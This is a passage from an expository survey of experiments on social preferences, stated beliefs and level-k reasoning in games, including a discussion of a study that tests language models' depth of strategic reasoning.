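Other concerns depend on what the other player is like or what he intends. In David Levine's 1998 model, the weight a player puts on the other's payoff depends partly on how altruistic she thinks he is. In psychological games, a framework from the late 1980s, beliefs enter utility directly, so she might feel guilty about defecting only if she thinks he expected her to cooperate. Such preferences are harder to identify because there is no fixed table of utilities to combine with a belief. If she hears that he is generous and then cooperates, the news may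 have changed her prediction of his choice, the weight she puts on his payoff, or both, and a researcher who varies one will usually vary the other.

In a sequential version of Healy's prisoner's dilemma, the second player saw the first player's choice. Second movers reported more selfish utilities when the first mover had defected (p = 0.004). Healy suspects that many of them waited to see the choice before filling in their utilities. If so, the utilities they reported for the same dollar amounts depended on how the other player had just treated them, though the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

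### Stated utilities in the prisoner's dilemma

Healy's simultaneous game, with payments of 15, 10, 5 and 1 dollars, can be used to check which of these concerns people have. The table groups subjects by which action their stated utilities favoured against each of the other player's actions, and gives a linear utility that would produce each pattern.

| Better reply to C, to D | A utility that fits | Share of subjects | Cooperated when C was better | Cooperated when D was better |
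|---|---|---|---|---|
| **D, D** | Own money only | 68.0% | – | 18 of 97 |
| **C, D** | Inequity aversion with guilt above 0.36 | 19.7% | 15 of 20 | 3 of 9 |
| **D, C** | Altruism with θ between 0.40 and 0.56 | 2.7% | 1 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| **C, C** | Altruism with θ above 0.56 | 9.5% | 8 of 14 | – |

Just four of the 147 subjects were altruists who cooperate only when they expect defection. About seven times as many wanted to match the other player's action. So if a cooperator in this game was best responding and her belief mattered to her choice, she probably expected the other player to cooperate. Such altruists were rare partly because only a narrow range of θ produces their pattern of choices. The range is wider in the earlier example, from 0.25 to 0.67, so the same population might include more of them in that game.

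Neither formula accounts for all the non-selfish subjects. Inequity aversion can never make cooperation the better reply to defection, so it does not fit the 9.5 per cent who preferred to cooperate whatever the other player did. Under Fehr and Schmidt's restrictions on envy and guilt, an inequity-averse player in this game would cooperate only if she thought the other player would cooperate with a probability of at least two thirds, but only 30.4 per cent of subjects cooperated. The 15 who wanted to match the other player's choice and cooperated consistently with their beliefs must either have greatly overestimated the chance of cooperation or have had utilities of some other form.

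Stated beliefs were related to choices among the matching type, for whom beliefs should matter. Three quarters of them cooperated when their beliefs made cooperating the better choice, compared with a third when their beliefs made defecting better, although only nine people were in the second group. But the largest group of inconsistent choices came from the 18 selfish players who cooperated. Healy thinks they valued cooperating for its own sake.

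The obvious alternative explanation is that a few careless subjects caused most of the inconsistencies. If so, the same subjects should have been inconsistent in several games. Healy found no significant correlation between inconsistency in one game and inconsistency in another for any of the ten pairs of two-by-two games. This is evidence against carelessness as a lasting trait, but it doesn't rule out occasional mistakes by everyone, which would also produce no correlation.

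Social preferences could explain much less in two other games, where over 90 per cent of subjects reported selfish utilities. In the first, the row player had a dominant action, and all 67 selfish column players reported beliefs that made R their best response. Fourteen still chose L, perhaps to avoid any risk of an outcome that paid both players 1 dollar. The second game had two equilibria, each favouring a different player. Of 53 selfish column players whose beliefs implied that they should give way, 27 held out for their own preferred equilibrium, although the median belief in the group was that the row player would hold out with probability 0.9. When column players could see the row player's choice before choosing, 28 of 30 chose R in the first game and 26 of 28 gave way in the second. Most of the inconsistency therefore seems to come from acting under uncertainty about another person,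 which the values subjects state for outcomes that are certain do not capture.

### Altruists and people who expect altruism

In the centipede game, selfish players can behave like altruists because they expect to meet altruists. Two players take turns choosing either to take, which ends the game, or to pass. Suppose that taking now gives a player 17 dollars and her opponent 14. If she passes and he takes, she gets 16 and he gets 20. If both pass and she then takes, she gets 22 and he gets 19. A selfish player should pass if she thinks he will pass with probability above 1/6. An altruist who puts a weight θ above 1/6 on his payoff, relative to her own, should pass whatever she expects him to do, because she gives up at most 1 dollar to give him 6.

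Healy ran three main versions with six decision points, and asked for utilities and beliefs in the last two of four plays.

| | Low risk | High risk | Winner takes nearly all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Subjects** | 54 | 36 | 62 |
| **What passing risks, and what it may gain** | $1 to gain $5 | $2 to gain $1 | Nearly everything to gain $4 |
| **Situations in which stated utilities favoured passing whatever the opponent did next** | 43.7% | 8.9% | 8.7% |

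In the low-risk version, subjects whose utilities favoured passing did so 89.7 per cent of the time. An accurate player would therefore have expected at least 39 per cent of opponents to pass, and just over half of the other subjects' beliefs exceeded 39 per cent. In the final play, nobody took at any of the first three decision points. In the winner-takes-nearly-all version, 68 per cent of first movers took immediately.

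The stated utilities and beliefs of subjects in the low-risk version suggest that many of them reasoned well enough about a population that included altruists. An analyst who assumed that all players were selfish would conclude that these subjects could not reason backwards from the end of the game. Healy's evidence on why selfish subjects expected passing is weaker. They might have expected to meet altruists, or selfish opponents who made mistakes. If they expected mistakes, subjects who thought the opponent more likely to be rational should have been less likely to expect a pass. At the fifth decision point, the correlation between these two beliefs was positive (0.41) but not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

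### Stated beliefs and play in larger games

People fail to best respond to their stated beliefs more often when each player has three actions. In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) had subjects play 14 three-by-three games once each and state how likely they thought each of the opponent's actions was. Subjects best responded to their own stated beliefs in just over half of the games, compared with about a third if they had chosen at random.

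Subjects' stated beliefs tended to imply deeper strategic thinking than their actions did, which matters for researchers who use such beliefs to assign people to levels of reasoning. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker also estimated a joint statistical model of actions and stated beliefs. Even after allowing for noisy decisions, they rejected the hypothesis that the same beliefs lay behind both. They concluded that subjects see a game differently when choosing an action than when stating a belief.

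Rey-Biel (2009), in *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games*, found less inconsistency, with 67.2 per cent of actions in ten three-by-three games being best responses. Some of these games were constant-sum, meaning the two payoffs always add up to the same total. In those games, concern for efficiency gives a player no reason to help her opponent, although dislike of inequality still might.

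Both studies calculate best responses from the player's own payoff, so an altruist who acts on her beliefs may appear to ignore them. Alempaki, Colman and colleagues (*Investigating the failure to best respond in experimental games*, 2019) tested how much of the inconsistency between beliefs and choices this explains. At the University of Nottingham, 100 students each played eight three-by-three games. For each game, a student first ranked the possible pairs of payments from best to worst, then estimated how many of the ten students in the other role would choose each action. She then chose her own action with both sets of answers still on screen.

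Fifty-four per cent of choices were best responses when outcomes were valued by the student's own payoff, and allowing for risk aversion did not change this figure. The figure rose to 57 per cent when outcomes were valued by the student's own ranking of them. Almost all of the increase came from the 44 students whose rankings showed a dislike of inequality, whose rate rose from 54 to 61 per cent. The rate for the 55 students who ranked outcomes selfishly was 55 per cent on either measure.

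People who show no concern for others still fail to best respond in 45 per cent of their choices, so such concern cannot explain those failures. Alempaki and colleagues think some irreducible noise may be the cause. Consistent with this, failures were more common when they cost less. Students were also less likely to choose their best response if it could lead to the lowest payment in the game, much like the column players in Healy's experiment who avoided the 1-dollar outcome.

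### A ranking is not a utility

The increase from 54 to 57 per cent may understate the role of social preferences, because Alempaki and colleagues had to treat ranks as utilities. A ranking gives the order of the outcomes but not how much better one is than another, and a player's best response depends on those differences when the player is unsure what the other will choose.

The first example shows how much this can matter. We can give each of the two players 4 points for her favourite outcome, 3 for the next, and so on.

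| Outcome | Altruist's utility | Altruist's points | Inequity-averse player's utility | Inequity-averse player's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| **She cooperates, he defects** | 2.5 | 2 | −3 | 1 |
| **She defects, he cooperates** | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| **Both defect** | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Calculated from the points, the altruist should cooperate if *p* is below 0.5, and the inequity-averse player if *p* is above 0.5. Their actual thresholds are 2/3 and 0.8. Suppose each believes that the other player will cooperate with probability 0.6. The altruist then cooperates and the inequity-averse player defects. Both choices are best responses, but a researcher working from the players' rankings would record two failures to best respond. The rankings correctly show that a higher *p* makes cooperation less attractive to the altruist and more attractive to the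 inequity-averse player, but they don't determine either player's threshold.

Healy's comparisons between outcomes and gambles avoid this problem because they measure distances as well as order, but they take subjects much more effort than a ranking. A ranking probably also contains fewer mistakes, and it may be enough for a researcher who only wants to know which kind of concern a subject has.

### Whether the stated belief is the one she acts on

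People can give different answers when asked about the same belief more than once, even if they answer sincerely. Friedman and Ward (2019), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, measured this variation by asking subjects for the same belief repeatedly. The subjects, 110 students at Columbia University and Barnard College, played versions of the following game, in which each point was worth a 1 per cent chance of winning 10 dollars. The amount X took six values between 1 and 80.

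| | Column plays L | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays U** | X, 0 | 0, 20 |
| **Row plays D** | 0, 20 | 20, 0 |

Subjects first played 20 rounds without any questions about beliefs. In another 40 rounds, they stated the probability that a randomly selected participant had chosen a given action in the first part, and then played against such a participant. They saw each value of X five times in this part and never learned any results, so they had no new information between answers.

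A subject's five answers for the same game still spanned 23 percentage points on average. Careless typing might explain some of this, but a subject's actions tended to change along with her answers, so her beliefs must have changed too. Friedman and Ward estimate that these changes in beliefs mattered as much for explaining choices as noise in the choice of action given a belief. Logit models usually attribute all of the noise to the choice of action.

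Subjects' beliefs moved in the right direction when X changed, but were biased on average. Column players best responded to their stated beliefs 85 per cent of the time and row players 64 per cent, and the games with a low X lowered the row players' rate. These rates are calculated as if players cared only about their own points, but in the low-X games a little altruism would change the row player's best response. When X is 1 and the column player chooses L, U gives the row player 1 point and D gives the column player 20. Any θ between 0.05 and 1 therefore makes D better for the row player whatever she expects. Some of the row players' apparent errors could be altruism, but the experiment did not measure the utilities needed to tell how many.

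Wolff and Folli (2024), in *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, explain the gap between beliefs and actions with a model of belief sampling. A player has a range of probabilities in mind and draws one from it each time she needs a belief, so she may act on one draw and report another. Suppose the inequity-averse player from the first example draws beliefs uniformly between 0.7 and 0.95. A draw is above her threshold of 0.8 with probability 0.6. If she draws independently for her action and her report, the two will conflict with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48 per cent, even though she best responds to the draw she acts on.

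In Wolff and Folli's main experiment, 55 participants at the University of Konstanz tried to choose a different box, out of four, from the one an earlier participant had chosen. They best responded to their stated beliefs about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random choice. Seeing more of the earlier choices did not raise this rate, although Wolff and Folli had expected it to. They explained this with the sampling model, in which information that contradicts what a person already thinks can make her less certain. They then tested the model in two further experiments. In one, participants stated their beliefs again after a seven-second pause with no new information, and often gave different answers. People with more uncertain beliefs were also less consistent, even after allowing for the cost of a mistake.

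Sampling explains random mismatches between reported beliefs and actions better than systematic ones. If subjects drew their reports and actions from the same range of beliefs, it is not clear why the reports should look more sophisticated than the actions, as Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found. That result fits better with their explanation that the two tasks lead people to think about the game differently.

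Consistency between a subject's choice and her reported belief is also hard to interpret, because she may choose first and then report a belief that justifies her choice. To isolate the effect of beliefs on actions, Costa-Gomes, Huck and Weizsäcker (2014), in *Beliefs and actions in the trust game*, created instrumental variables for beliefs, which are sources of variation that affect a subject's action only by changing her belief.

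### Whether asking changes the answer

Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found that asking subjects about their beliefs mostly had no significant effect on their later actions. Alempaki and colleagues compared their subjects with 94 others who played the same games without ranking outcomes or stating beliefs. They found no significant difference in how often the two groups chose the actions that equilibrium or simple level-k models predict.

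Friedman and Ward did find that actions changed between the part without belief questions and the part with them, but only for row players, whose payoffs were asymmetric. To check whether practice explained the change, they had another 54 subjects play both parts without the questions, and these subjects' actions did not change. Their best guess is that the questions made row players think harder about the opponent. If so, row players' stated beliefs may differ from those they held before anyone asked.

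In Healy's experiments the exception was the game with two equilibria. When asked about their utilities and beliefs, 93 per cent of row players held out for the equilibrium they preferred, compared with 63 per cent when not asked. Healy argues that such questions should, if anything, make subjects more consistent, and that his results therefore give a minimum for the inconsistency in ordinary experiments. This game fits that argument poorly, because holding out was the most common form of inconsistency there and the questions seem to have increased it. Healy notes that subjects who were not asked may also have held different beliefs, in which case holding out may have been less of a mistake.

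### Estimating preferences and beliefs about preferences together

A researcher can try to estimate both a player's concern for the other player's payoff and her beliefs about the other player's choice without asking subjects any questions, by using choices in a game that offers many actions. *Simultaneously Modeling Humans' Preferences and their Beliefs about Others' Preferences* (Ficici and Pfeffer, 2008) starts from a finding that people often offer more in negotiations than the other side requires. A generous proposer may like to give, or she may wrongly think that the responder would reject anything less.

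In their game, two players hold coloured chips that let them move across a board towards a goal. The proposer offers an exchange of chips. The responder can accept it, accept an offer from somebody else or refuse both. Each possible offer changes the proposer's score by some amount *x* and the responder's by some amount *y*. The model for one type of proposer facing one type of responder is

Proposer's utility from the exchange: U = w₁ · x + w₂ · y

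Responder's utility, as the proposer imagines it: V = v₁ · y + v₂ · x

Probability of acceptance, as she imagines it: A = exp(V) / [exp(V) + 1 + exp(z)]

*z* is what she thinks the rival offer is worth to the responder. Her choices among offers follow the logit formula, with U · A as the expected utility of each offer. If w₁ is positive, her utility is the altruistic one from the start of this section, with θ = w₂/w₁.

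Ficici and Pfeffer prove that no two sets of weights for one type of proposer give the same expected utilities over all possible offers. As offers get better for the responder, the proposer becomes almost certain that he will accept, so A approaches 1 and her expected utility depends only on her own weights. Once these are known, her choices among offers that he might refuse reveal *v* and *z*. This works because each offer has its own probability of acceptance. It would not work in a simultaneous game, where the other player cannot respond to her action and she therefore holds the same belief about his action whichever one she considers.

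The proof depends on the formulas, including the assumption that utility is linear however large the gains become, and on offers more extreme than any real players can make. It also leaves out risk aversion, which Ficici and Pfeffer acknowledge as a third explanation for generosity, since a cautious proposer may offer more to make acceptance more likely.

They fitted several versions of the model to 536 offers from 69 people. The table shows each version's average negative log-likelihood on new offers, where lower values mean better predictions.

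| What the model assumes about the proposer | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| She picks an offer at random | 5.01 |
| She thinks the responder has her own preferences | 4.50 |
| She has no beliefs about the responder | 4.42 |
| Her beliefs about responders are correct | 4.09 |
| All proposers share the same beliefs, right or wrong | 4.08 |
| Proposers' beliefs may differ and may be wrong | 4.07 |

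Proposers clearly took the responder into account. Ficici and Pfeffer also reject the idea that proposers expected the responder to be like themselves. This is in tension with Healy's centipede results, in which 78 per cent of selfish subjects guessed that their opponent was selfish and 67 per cent of altruists guessed that theirs was an altruist. The comparison in the table is somewhat unfair to the idea, because the version that assumes it lets each proposer imagine only one type of responder, while the three best versions allow two. The roles in the negotiation also differ more than those in the centipede game, so a proposer had more reason to expect the responder to weigh things differently.

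The evidence that beliefs were wrong is weak. The most flexible version of the model predicted only slightly better than the one with correct beliefs (p = 0.07). About 67 per cent of responders belonged to a type that cared mainly about its own gain, but in a representative run of the flexible version, one group of proposers believed that share was 49 per cent and the other believed it was 97 per cent. If these beliefs and correct ones predict offers almost equally well, 536 offers are probably too few to determine what proposers believed, even though the model would identify their beliefs from unlimited data.

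## Inferring how many steps of reasoning a player takes

Most of the methods so far treat payoffs as the unknown. Researchers who study depth of reasoning instead take the payments in the experiment as the players' utilities and try to infer the rule each player used to choose an action. In a level-k model, this means finding *k*, which is possible only if players at different levels choose differently, and in many games they do not.

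### When different levels choose the same action

Suppose two players each claim part of a pool of *q* items. If the claims fit into the pool, both players get what they claimed, and otherwise they get nothing. As long as every item is worth something to a player, her best reply to a claim of *s* is to take everything that is left, so

Level 0: s

Level 1: q − s

Level 2: q − (q − s) = s

*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) derives an example from a negotiation game that earlier researchers had used to measure language models' depth of reasoning. If there are 10 items and level-0 players claim 3, every even level claims 3 and every odd level claims 7, so an observer cannot tell someone who thinks two steps ahead from someone who does not think about the other player. This overlap occurs whatever level 0 claims and however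 the players value the items, so more data from the same game would not help.

Let a(0) be the level-0 action and a(k) the best reply to a(k − 1). Zhang and Sarkar call a game distinguishable up to level K if

a(i) ≠ a(j) whenever 0 ≤ i < j ≤ K

No game with finitely many actions meets this condition for every K, because the sequence must eventually repeat an action. If the sequence contains *r* different actions, the condition can hold only for K up to r − 1. In a two-by-two game where level 0 picks a single action, an observer can therefore at most distinguish level 0 from level 1.

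One of their games separates levels of reasoning much better. Two players each choose a whole number from 50 to 70 and receive that amount, plus a bonus of 24 for being exactly 2 below the other player or 8 for being exactly 1 below. If level 0 picks 70 and each higher level best replies to the one below, level 1 picks 68, level 2 picks 66, and so on down to 50 at level 10. Since 48 is not allowed, the best reply to 50 is 70, so level 11 chooses the same number as level 0. The inferred level also depends on what level 0 is assumed to pick. A choice of 68 is level 1 if level 0 picks 70, but level 7 if level 0 picks 60.

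A player could also find the level-6 number by spotting the pattern and subtracting 2 six times, without working out any best replies. Zhang and Sarkar designed another game in which this shortcut fails. Five players in a ring choose numbers from 1 to 20. Each receives her number, plus a bonus of 10 if it is exactly 3 below her left neighbour's and a bonus of 3 if it is exactly 7 above her right neighbour's. Players at levels 0 to 3 choose 20, 17, 14 and 11 respectively. A level-4 player expects her neighbours to choose 11, so she would earn 18 by choosing 8 and 21 by choosing 18. She therefore chooses 18, not the 8 she would reach by subtracting 3 again.

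### Testing language models

Zhang and Sarkar had four language models play these two games, an all-pay auction and a demand game. In the auction, both players pay their bids and the higher bidder wins 12. In the demand game, they each demand part of a prize of 20. If the demands add up to more than 20, the player with the lower demand still receives 80 per cent of it. The opponents were at levels 0 to 9, and the correct answer was always the action one level above the opponent's. The prompt either described the opponent's level or let the model look up 30 of the opponent's past choices, drawn from a logit best response. The table gives the range of scores across the four models, with the opponent's precision at its highest setting.

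| Game | Correct when told the level | Correct when shown past choices |
|---|---|---|
| **Numbers from 50 to 70** | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| **Ring of five** | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| **All-pay auction** | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| **Demand game** | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest score in each row of the first column. Beyond level 4 it tended to stop one level short, although the best replies it worked out were correct. The prompts also switched at that point from describing levels in words, such as "a basic strategic thinker", to giving them as numbers, so what looks like a limit on depth may be an effect of the wording. Zhang and Sarkar acknowledge that their design cannot separate the two.

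The scoring at least partly explains the low scores in the second column. The "correct" action is the best reply to an opponent who always plays the action for its level, but the past choices were noisy. The formula for the noise implies the following average payoffs against three of the opponents.

| Opponent | Answer scored as correct | Best reply to the noisy opponent |
|---|---|---|
| **Auction, level 4 (usually bids 4)** | Bid 5, earning 4.0 | Bid 6, earning 4.9 |
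| **Demand game, level 3 (usually demands 17)** | Demand 16, earning 5.7 | Demand 13, earning 9.4 |
| **Numbers from 50 to 70, level 9 (usually picks 52)** | Pick 50, earning 68.3 | Pick 68, earning 70.2 |

A model that best responded to these opponents' past choices would have been marked wrong in all three cases. Against the level-9 opponent in the last row, the models picked 70 in 64 of 80 trials. Zhang and Sarkar interpret this as falling back on level 0, but 70 earns more than the answer they scored as correct. In the auction, 78 to 90 per cent of bids were within one level of the answer scored as correct, which is consistent with the models bidding slightly more to allow for noise. The same problem arises with people, because a player who allows for others' mistakes may not choose the action the level-k model assigns to her.

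### Players who switch between rules

Even when every rule predicts a different action, an observer cannot tell from a single game whether each person sticks to one rule. If half of a population always plays the equilibrium action and half always plays the level-1 action, the data look the same as if everyone chose between the two at random with equal probability. Kline studies how many games an observer needs to tell such populations apart when the utilities are known.

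A second game separates these two populations, because the same person uses both rules in only one of them. But two games cannot separate every pair of populations, such as the pair in one of Kline's examples. In one population, 16 per cent of people use the equilibrium rule with probability 0.65 and the rest use it with probability 0.4. In the other, 30 per cent use it with probability 0.3 and the rest with probability 0.5. In both populations, everyone uses the level-1 rule the rest of the time.

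| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| **Equilibrium action in both of two games** | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| **One of each** | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| **Level-1 action in both** | 32.2% | 32.2% |
| **Equilibrium action in all of three games** | 9.8% | 9.6% |

Kline proves that if there are at most R types of people, each with its own probabilities of using each rule, 2R − 1 suitable games are enough to identify the types and their shares. For two types, three games are enough. The third game separates the populations in the table, but the difference is so small that detecting it reliably would take well over ten thousand subjects.

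A suitable game must give a different prediction for each rule that predicts a single action. Kline also allows for "unanchored" reasoning, which does not start from a guess about level 0. A player who takes one step rules out every action that is not a best reply to anything the other player might do. With a second step, she also rules out actions that are best replies only to what the other player would have ruled out. She then picks from the remaining actions. Any action that survives two steps also survives one, so the observer cannot tell from a single choice how many steps she took. The observer can identify the number only if each extra step rules out more actions and he knows how she picks from the rest, for example with equal probability. Otherwise, a player who takes no steps but happens to favour actions that survive one step would look like someone who takes one.

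Kline applied the model to an experiment by Costa-Gomes and Crawford, in which 88 subjects played 16 guessing games without feedback. A player earns more the closer her guess is to the other player's guess multiplied by her own target. In the first game, her target is 0.7, and the other player can guess between 100 and 900. A level-1 player multiplies the midpoint of that range, 500, by 0.7 and guesses 350. A level-2 player guesses 105, and the equilibrium guess is 100. In the fifth game, all three rules predict 500, the highest guess allowed, so a guess of 500 doesn't show which of them a player follows.

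The data favoured five types, described below by their most common rules.

| Share of subjects | Rules used most often |
|---|---|
| **44%** | No steps (49%), one unanchored step (31%) |
| **20%** | Level 1 (70%) |
| **15%** | Level 2 (42%), one unanchored step (24%), level 1 (19%) |
| **15%** | Equilibrium (45%), one unanchored step (40%) |
| **6%** | Level 2 (90%) |

Only the smallest type uses a single rule nearly all the time, so a study that gave each subject one level would misdescribe most of them. The number of types is less certain. Six types fitted almost as well as five by both of Kline's measures, but his main theorem would require 11 suitable games for six types. Judging by the predictions he lists, only nine of the 16 games qualify, the minimum for five types.

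The largest type, players who take no steps, is also hard to interpret. In Kline's model, these players spread their guesses evenly over the whole range, as if guessing at random. Guesses that come from a rule outside the model could also be assigned to this type. Any model must restrict the rules it considers, because infinitely many rules agree on all the games in an experiment and differ on others.

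### Using beliefs to assign levels

When players at two different levels would choose the same action, their reported beliefs may still distinguish them. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, used choices and beliefs together to classify 394 students at Purdue University. Each student played 25 repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with a 75 per cent chance of another round after each one. Before each repeated game, the student chose one of ten plans for playing it, such as always defecting or copying the opponent's last move. In the first and last games, students also reported how likely they thought others were to choose each plan.

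A level-0 player chooses each of the ten plans equally often. When mutual cooperation paid the least, always defecting was the best reply to this mixture, so a level-1 player would choose it. A student could also choose it because it had the highest average payoff, without thinking about the opponent. But always defecting is also the best reply to an opponent who always defects, so a level-2 player may choose it too. One student who chose this plan was certain that others would as well, and Gill and Rosokha classified her as level 2. Another assigned a 50% probability to always defecting and 50% to a plan that punishes each defection twice, and her beliefs fitted neither level.

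Few students matched a level exactly, so Gill and Rosokha allowed both the belief and the choice to fall short by up to a proportion of the possible payoff. If this tolerance was too small, almost nobody fitted either level, and if it was too large, most people fitted both. They chose the tolerance that put the most students in exactly one level, which was 11.3 per cent in the first game and 11.8 per cent in the last.

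| | First game | Last game |
|---|---|---|
| **Level 1 only** | 14.7% | 7.6% |
| **Level 2 only** | 20.1% | 32.7% |
| **Both** | 34.5% | 25.6% |
| **Neither** | 30.7% | 34.1% |

In the first game, some students fitted both level 1 and level 2, and the more common level depends on how they are classified. When Gill and Rosokha assigned them to the level that better matched their beliefs, 41.6 per cent of all students were level 1 and 27.7 per cent were level 2. In the last game, level 2 was more common either way.

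The shift towards level 2 may reflect experience rather than deeper reasoning. After 24 games, a student may expect defection because she has seen a lot of it, without having worked out what a level-1 player would do. In the first game, students had no such experience, but they reported their beliefs after choosing a plan and may have adjusted those beliefs to justify the plan.

Among students who fitted exactly one level, those who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of abstract reasoning were 9 percentage points more likely to be level 2 rather than level 1. Ability seems to matter, but this result does not show that level-1 students were unable to reason further.

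### Changing the payoffs of a distant player

Another way to measure depth is to change something that matters to a player only if she reasons far enough. In the ring games that Terri Kneeland introduced in 2015, each player's payoff depends on her own action and that of one neighbour. *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?*, by Amanda Friedenberg and Kneeland, uses a ring game with four players and four actions. Between two versions of this game, the experimenter relabels player 1's actions, moving her dominant action from *a* to *d*, and leaves the other players' payoffs unchanged. If all players are rational and expect this of each other, they choose as follows.

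| Role | Payoff depends on the action of | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | Player 4 | a | d |
| **Player 2** | Player 1 | b | a |
| **Player 3** | Player 2 | c | b |
| **Player 4** | Player 3 | a | c |

Player 3 has a reason to switch from *c* to *b* only if she considers what player 2 expects player 1 to do, because neither her own payoffs nor player 2's have changed. Player 4 has to reason one step further. Each subject plays every role in both versions. If a subject chooses the actions in the table as players 1 and 2 but not as player 3, her choices are consistent with being rational and believing that others are rational, but not with also believing that others believe others are rational.

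To measure a subject's exact order of rationality, Kneeland assumed that people who reason only a few links along the ring ignore changes in the payoffs of players further away. Without this assumption, the actions in the table give only an upper limit on that order. A subject might choose *b* and then *a* as player 2 because she is sure that player 1 is rational, or because she thinks it likely.

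### Whether shallow reasoning reflects ability

Researchers often take a low level of reasoning as a sign that people cannot follow longer chains of "I think that you think". Friedenberg and Kneeland point out that a person may be able to follow them but doubt that others are rational. To test this, they measure two limits for each subject. The rationality bound is the number of steps for which she could believe that players are rational. The strategic bound is the number of steps for which she must believe that players have some method of choosing, rational or not. Reasoning about other people's methods also requires following such a chain, so if a subject's strategic bound is higher than her rationality bound, a lack of ability cannot explain the limit on her reasoning about rationality.

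For example, suppose a subject in the role of player 2 thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that player 1 is rational, and that otherwise he will pick the action that might pay him 6, because 6 is his lucky number. In the first version, she then expects to earn 15.2 pounds from action *d* and 13.2 from *b*. In the second version, her best action is *a*. Her choice changes with player 1's payoffs, so she must think he has some method, but she does not choose as she would if she were sure he was rational. Her rationality bound is 1 and her strategic bound is 2.

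Friedenberg and Kneeland ran the experiment with 295 students at University College London and could classify 267 of them.

| Bound | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Subjects with this rationality bound** | 132 | 84 | 7 | 44 |
| **Subjects with this strategic bound** | 39 | 57 | 38 | 133 |

The strategic bound was higher than the rationality bound for 159 subjects, or 60 per cent. The method assigns each subject the highest rationality bound and the lowest strategic bound consistent with their choices, so the true share may be larger if those choices were deliberate.

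Mistakes could also create a gap, since a subject who chose at random as player 4 would usually pick different actions in the two versions. To check, Friedenberg and Kneeland gave about half the subjects a second pair of games, in which player 1's payoffs were arranged differently but the actions in the table above stayed the same. If choices other than those actions were only mistakes, they should have been equally common in both pairs. Among subjects with a strategic bound of at least 2, 28 per cent of those in the first pair chose *c* and then *a* as player 2, compared with 1 per cent in the second. The overall difference in player 2's choices was clearly significant (p = 0.0001). The differences for players 3 and 4 were not, and for 66 of the 159 subjects the gap depends entirely on choices in those roles. The evidence that subjects could reason past their rationality bound is therefore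 strong for one link and weaker for longer chains. Still, subjects never chose many of the possible combinations of actions in these roles, which would be surprising if they were choosing at random.

The rationality bound also differed between the two pairs of games. In the first pair, 11 per cent of subjects had the highest bound, and in the second 22 per cent did, although subjects were assigned at random. Friedenberg and Kneeland explain this with a model in which people believe that others are either rational or follow a simple rule, and think rules that generally lead to higher payoffs are more likely. Under this model, a subject in the first pair chooses the actions in the table as player 2 only if she thinks the probability that player 1 is rational is at least 0.77. In the second pair, a probability of 0.58 can be enough. People who are equally confident that others are rational can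 therefore seem to reason to different depths in different games.

The model can also explain why only 38 per cent of subjects show a gap in Kneeland's earlier data, which come from ring games with three actions. The payoffs in those games gave people who were unsure of others' rationality little reason to choose differently from people who were sure of it.

Doubting others may even have been the better strategy. Among subjects with a strategic bound of 4, those with a lower rationality bound would have earned an average of £14.61 against this group of players, compared with £13.31 for those whose two bounds were equal.

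The same caution applies to level-k models. A level-2 player may be able to think ten steps ahead but believe that her opponent stops after one step. Her choice may not show that she doubts anyone's rationality, either. In the game with numbers from 50 to 70, a level-1 player picks 68 because she expects her opponent to pick 70. But 70 is the best reply to 50, which is the best reply to 52, and so on around the cycle back to 70. A player who believes that everyone is rational, that everyone believes this, and so on without limit could therefore also pick 68. Friedenberg and Kneeland make the same point about the game on which this one is based.

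## When strategic and non-strategic rules produce the same behaviour

A level-1 player expects her opponent to choose at random and best responds to that expectation. Another player never thinks about the opponent and picks the row with the highest average payoff for herself. Although only the first rule sounds strategic, both lead to the same choice in every game.

If the other player has *m* actions and she thinks each is equally likely, her expected utility from row *i* is

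U(i) = (1/m) · Σ u(i,j)

which is the average of the row. Noise does not separate the two players either, because a logit response to these averages has the same probabilities whether or not she thinks of them as expected utilities. In the game below, each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Column plays L | Column plays C | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays T** | 9, 1 | 0, 5 | 2, 3 |
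| **Row plays M** | 7, 0 | 2, 6 | 7, 7 |
| **Row plays B** | 4, 8 | 5, 4 | 4, 3 |

The rows' average payoffs are 3.67, 5.33 and 4.33, so both players choose M. M and R are best responses to each other, so a player who expects this equilibrium to be played also chooses M. A level-3 player chooses M too, because he expects a level-2 opponent to choose R. But a level-2 player chooses B, because he expects a level-1 opponent to choose C, the column with the highest average payoff for that opponent.

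In a 2001 experiment that tracked which payoffs subjects looked up, Miguel Costa-Gomes, Vincent Crawford and Bruno Broseta called the level-1 player "Naive". They defined her by her belief that the other player's actions are equally likely, but classed her as non-strategic. They put two other types in the same class: an optimist, who plays for her best possible payoff, and a pessimist, who guards against her worst. This makes sense if a strategic player is one who considers her opponent's incentives, since the Naive player's belief does not depend on them.

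Wright and Leyton-Brown point out that the optimist's rule, known as maxmax, is also a best response to the belief that the opponent will play the action that makes the optimist's best outcome possible. In the game above, the optimist picks T for the chance of 9, and she would also pick T if she were sure the opponent would play L.

A non-strategic rule can select an action that is not a best response to any belief. Suppose a player's three rows give her payoffs of 3 and 0, 0 and 3, and 1 and 1. A pessimist, who chooses the row with the highest minimum payoff, picks the last row. Whatever she believes, one of the other rows has an expected payoff of at least 1.5, so the last row is never a best response. This choice therefore rules out exact best response to any belief. But no choice can show that a player held a belief, because a non-strategic rule could always select the same action.

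### Defining strategic behaviour by responses to payoffs

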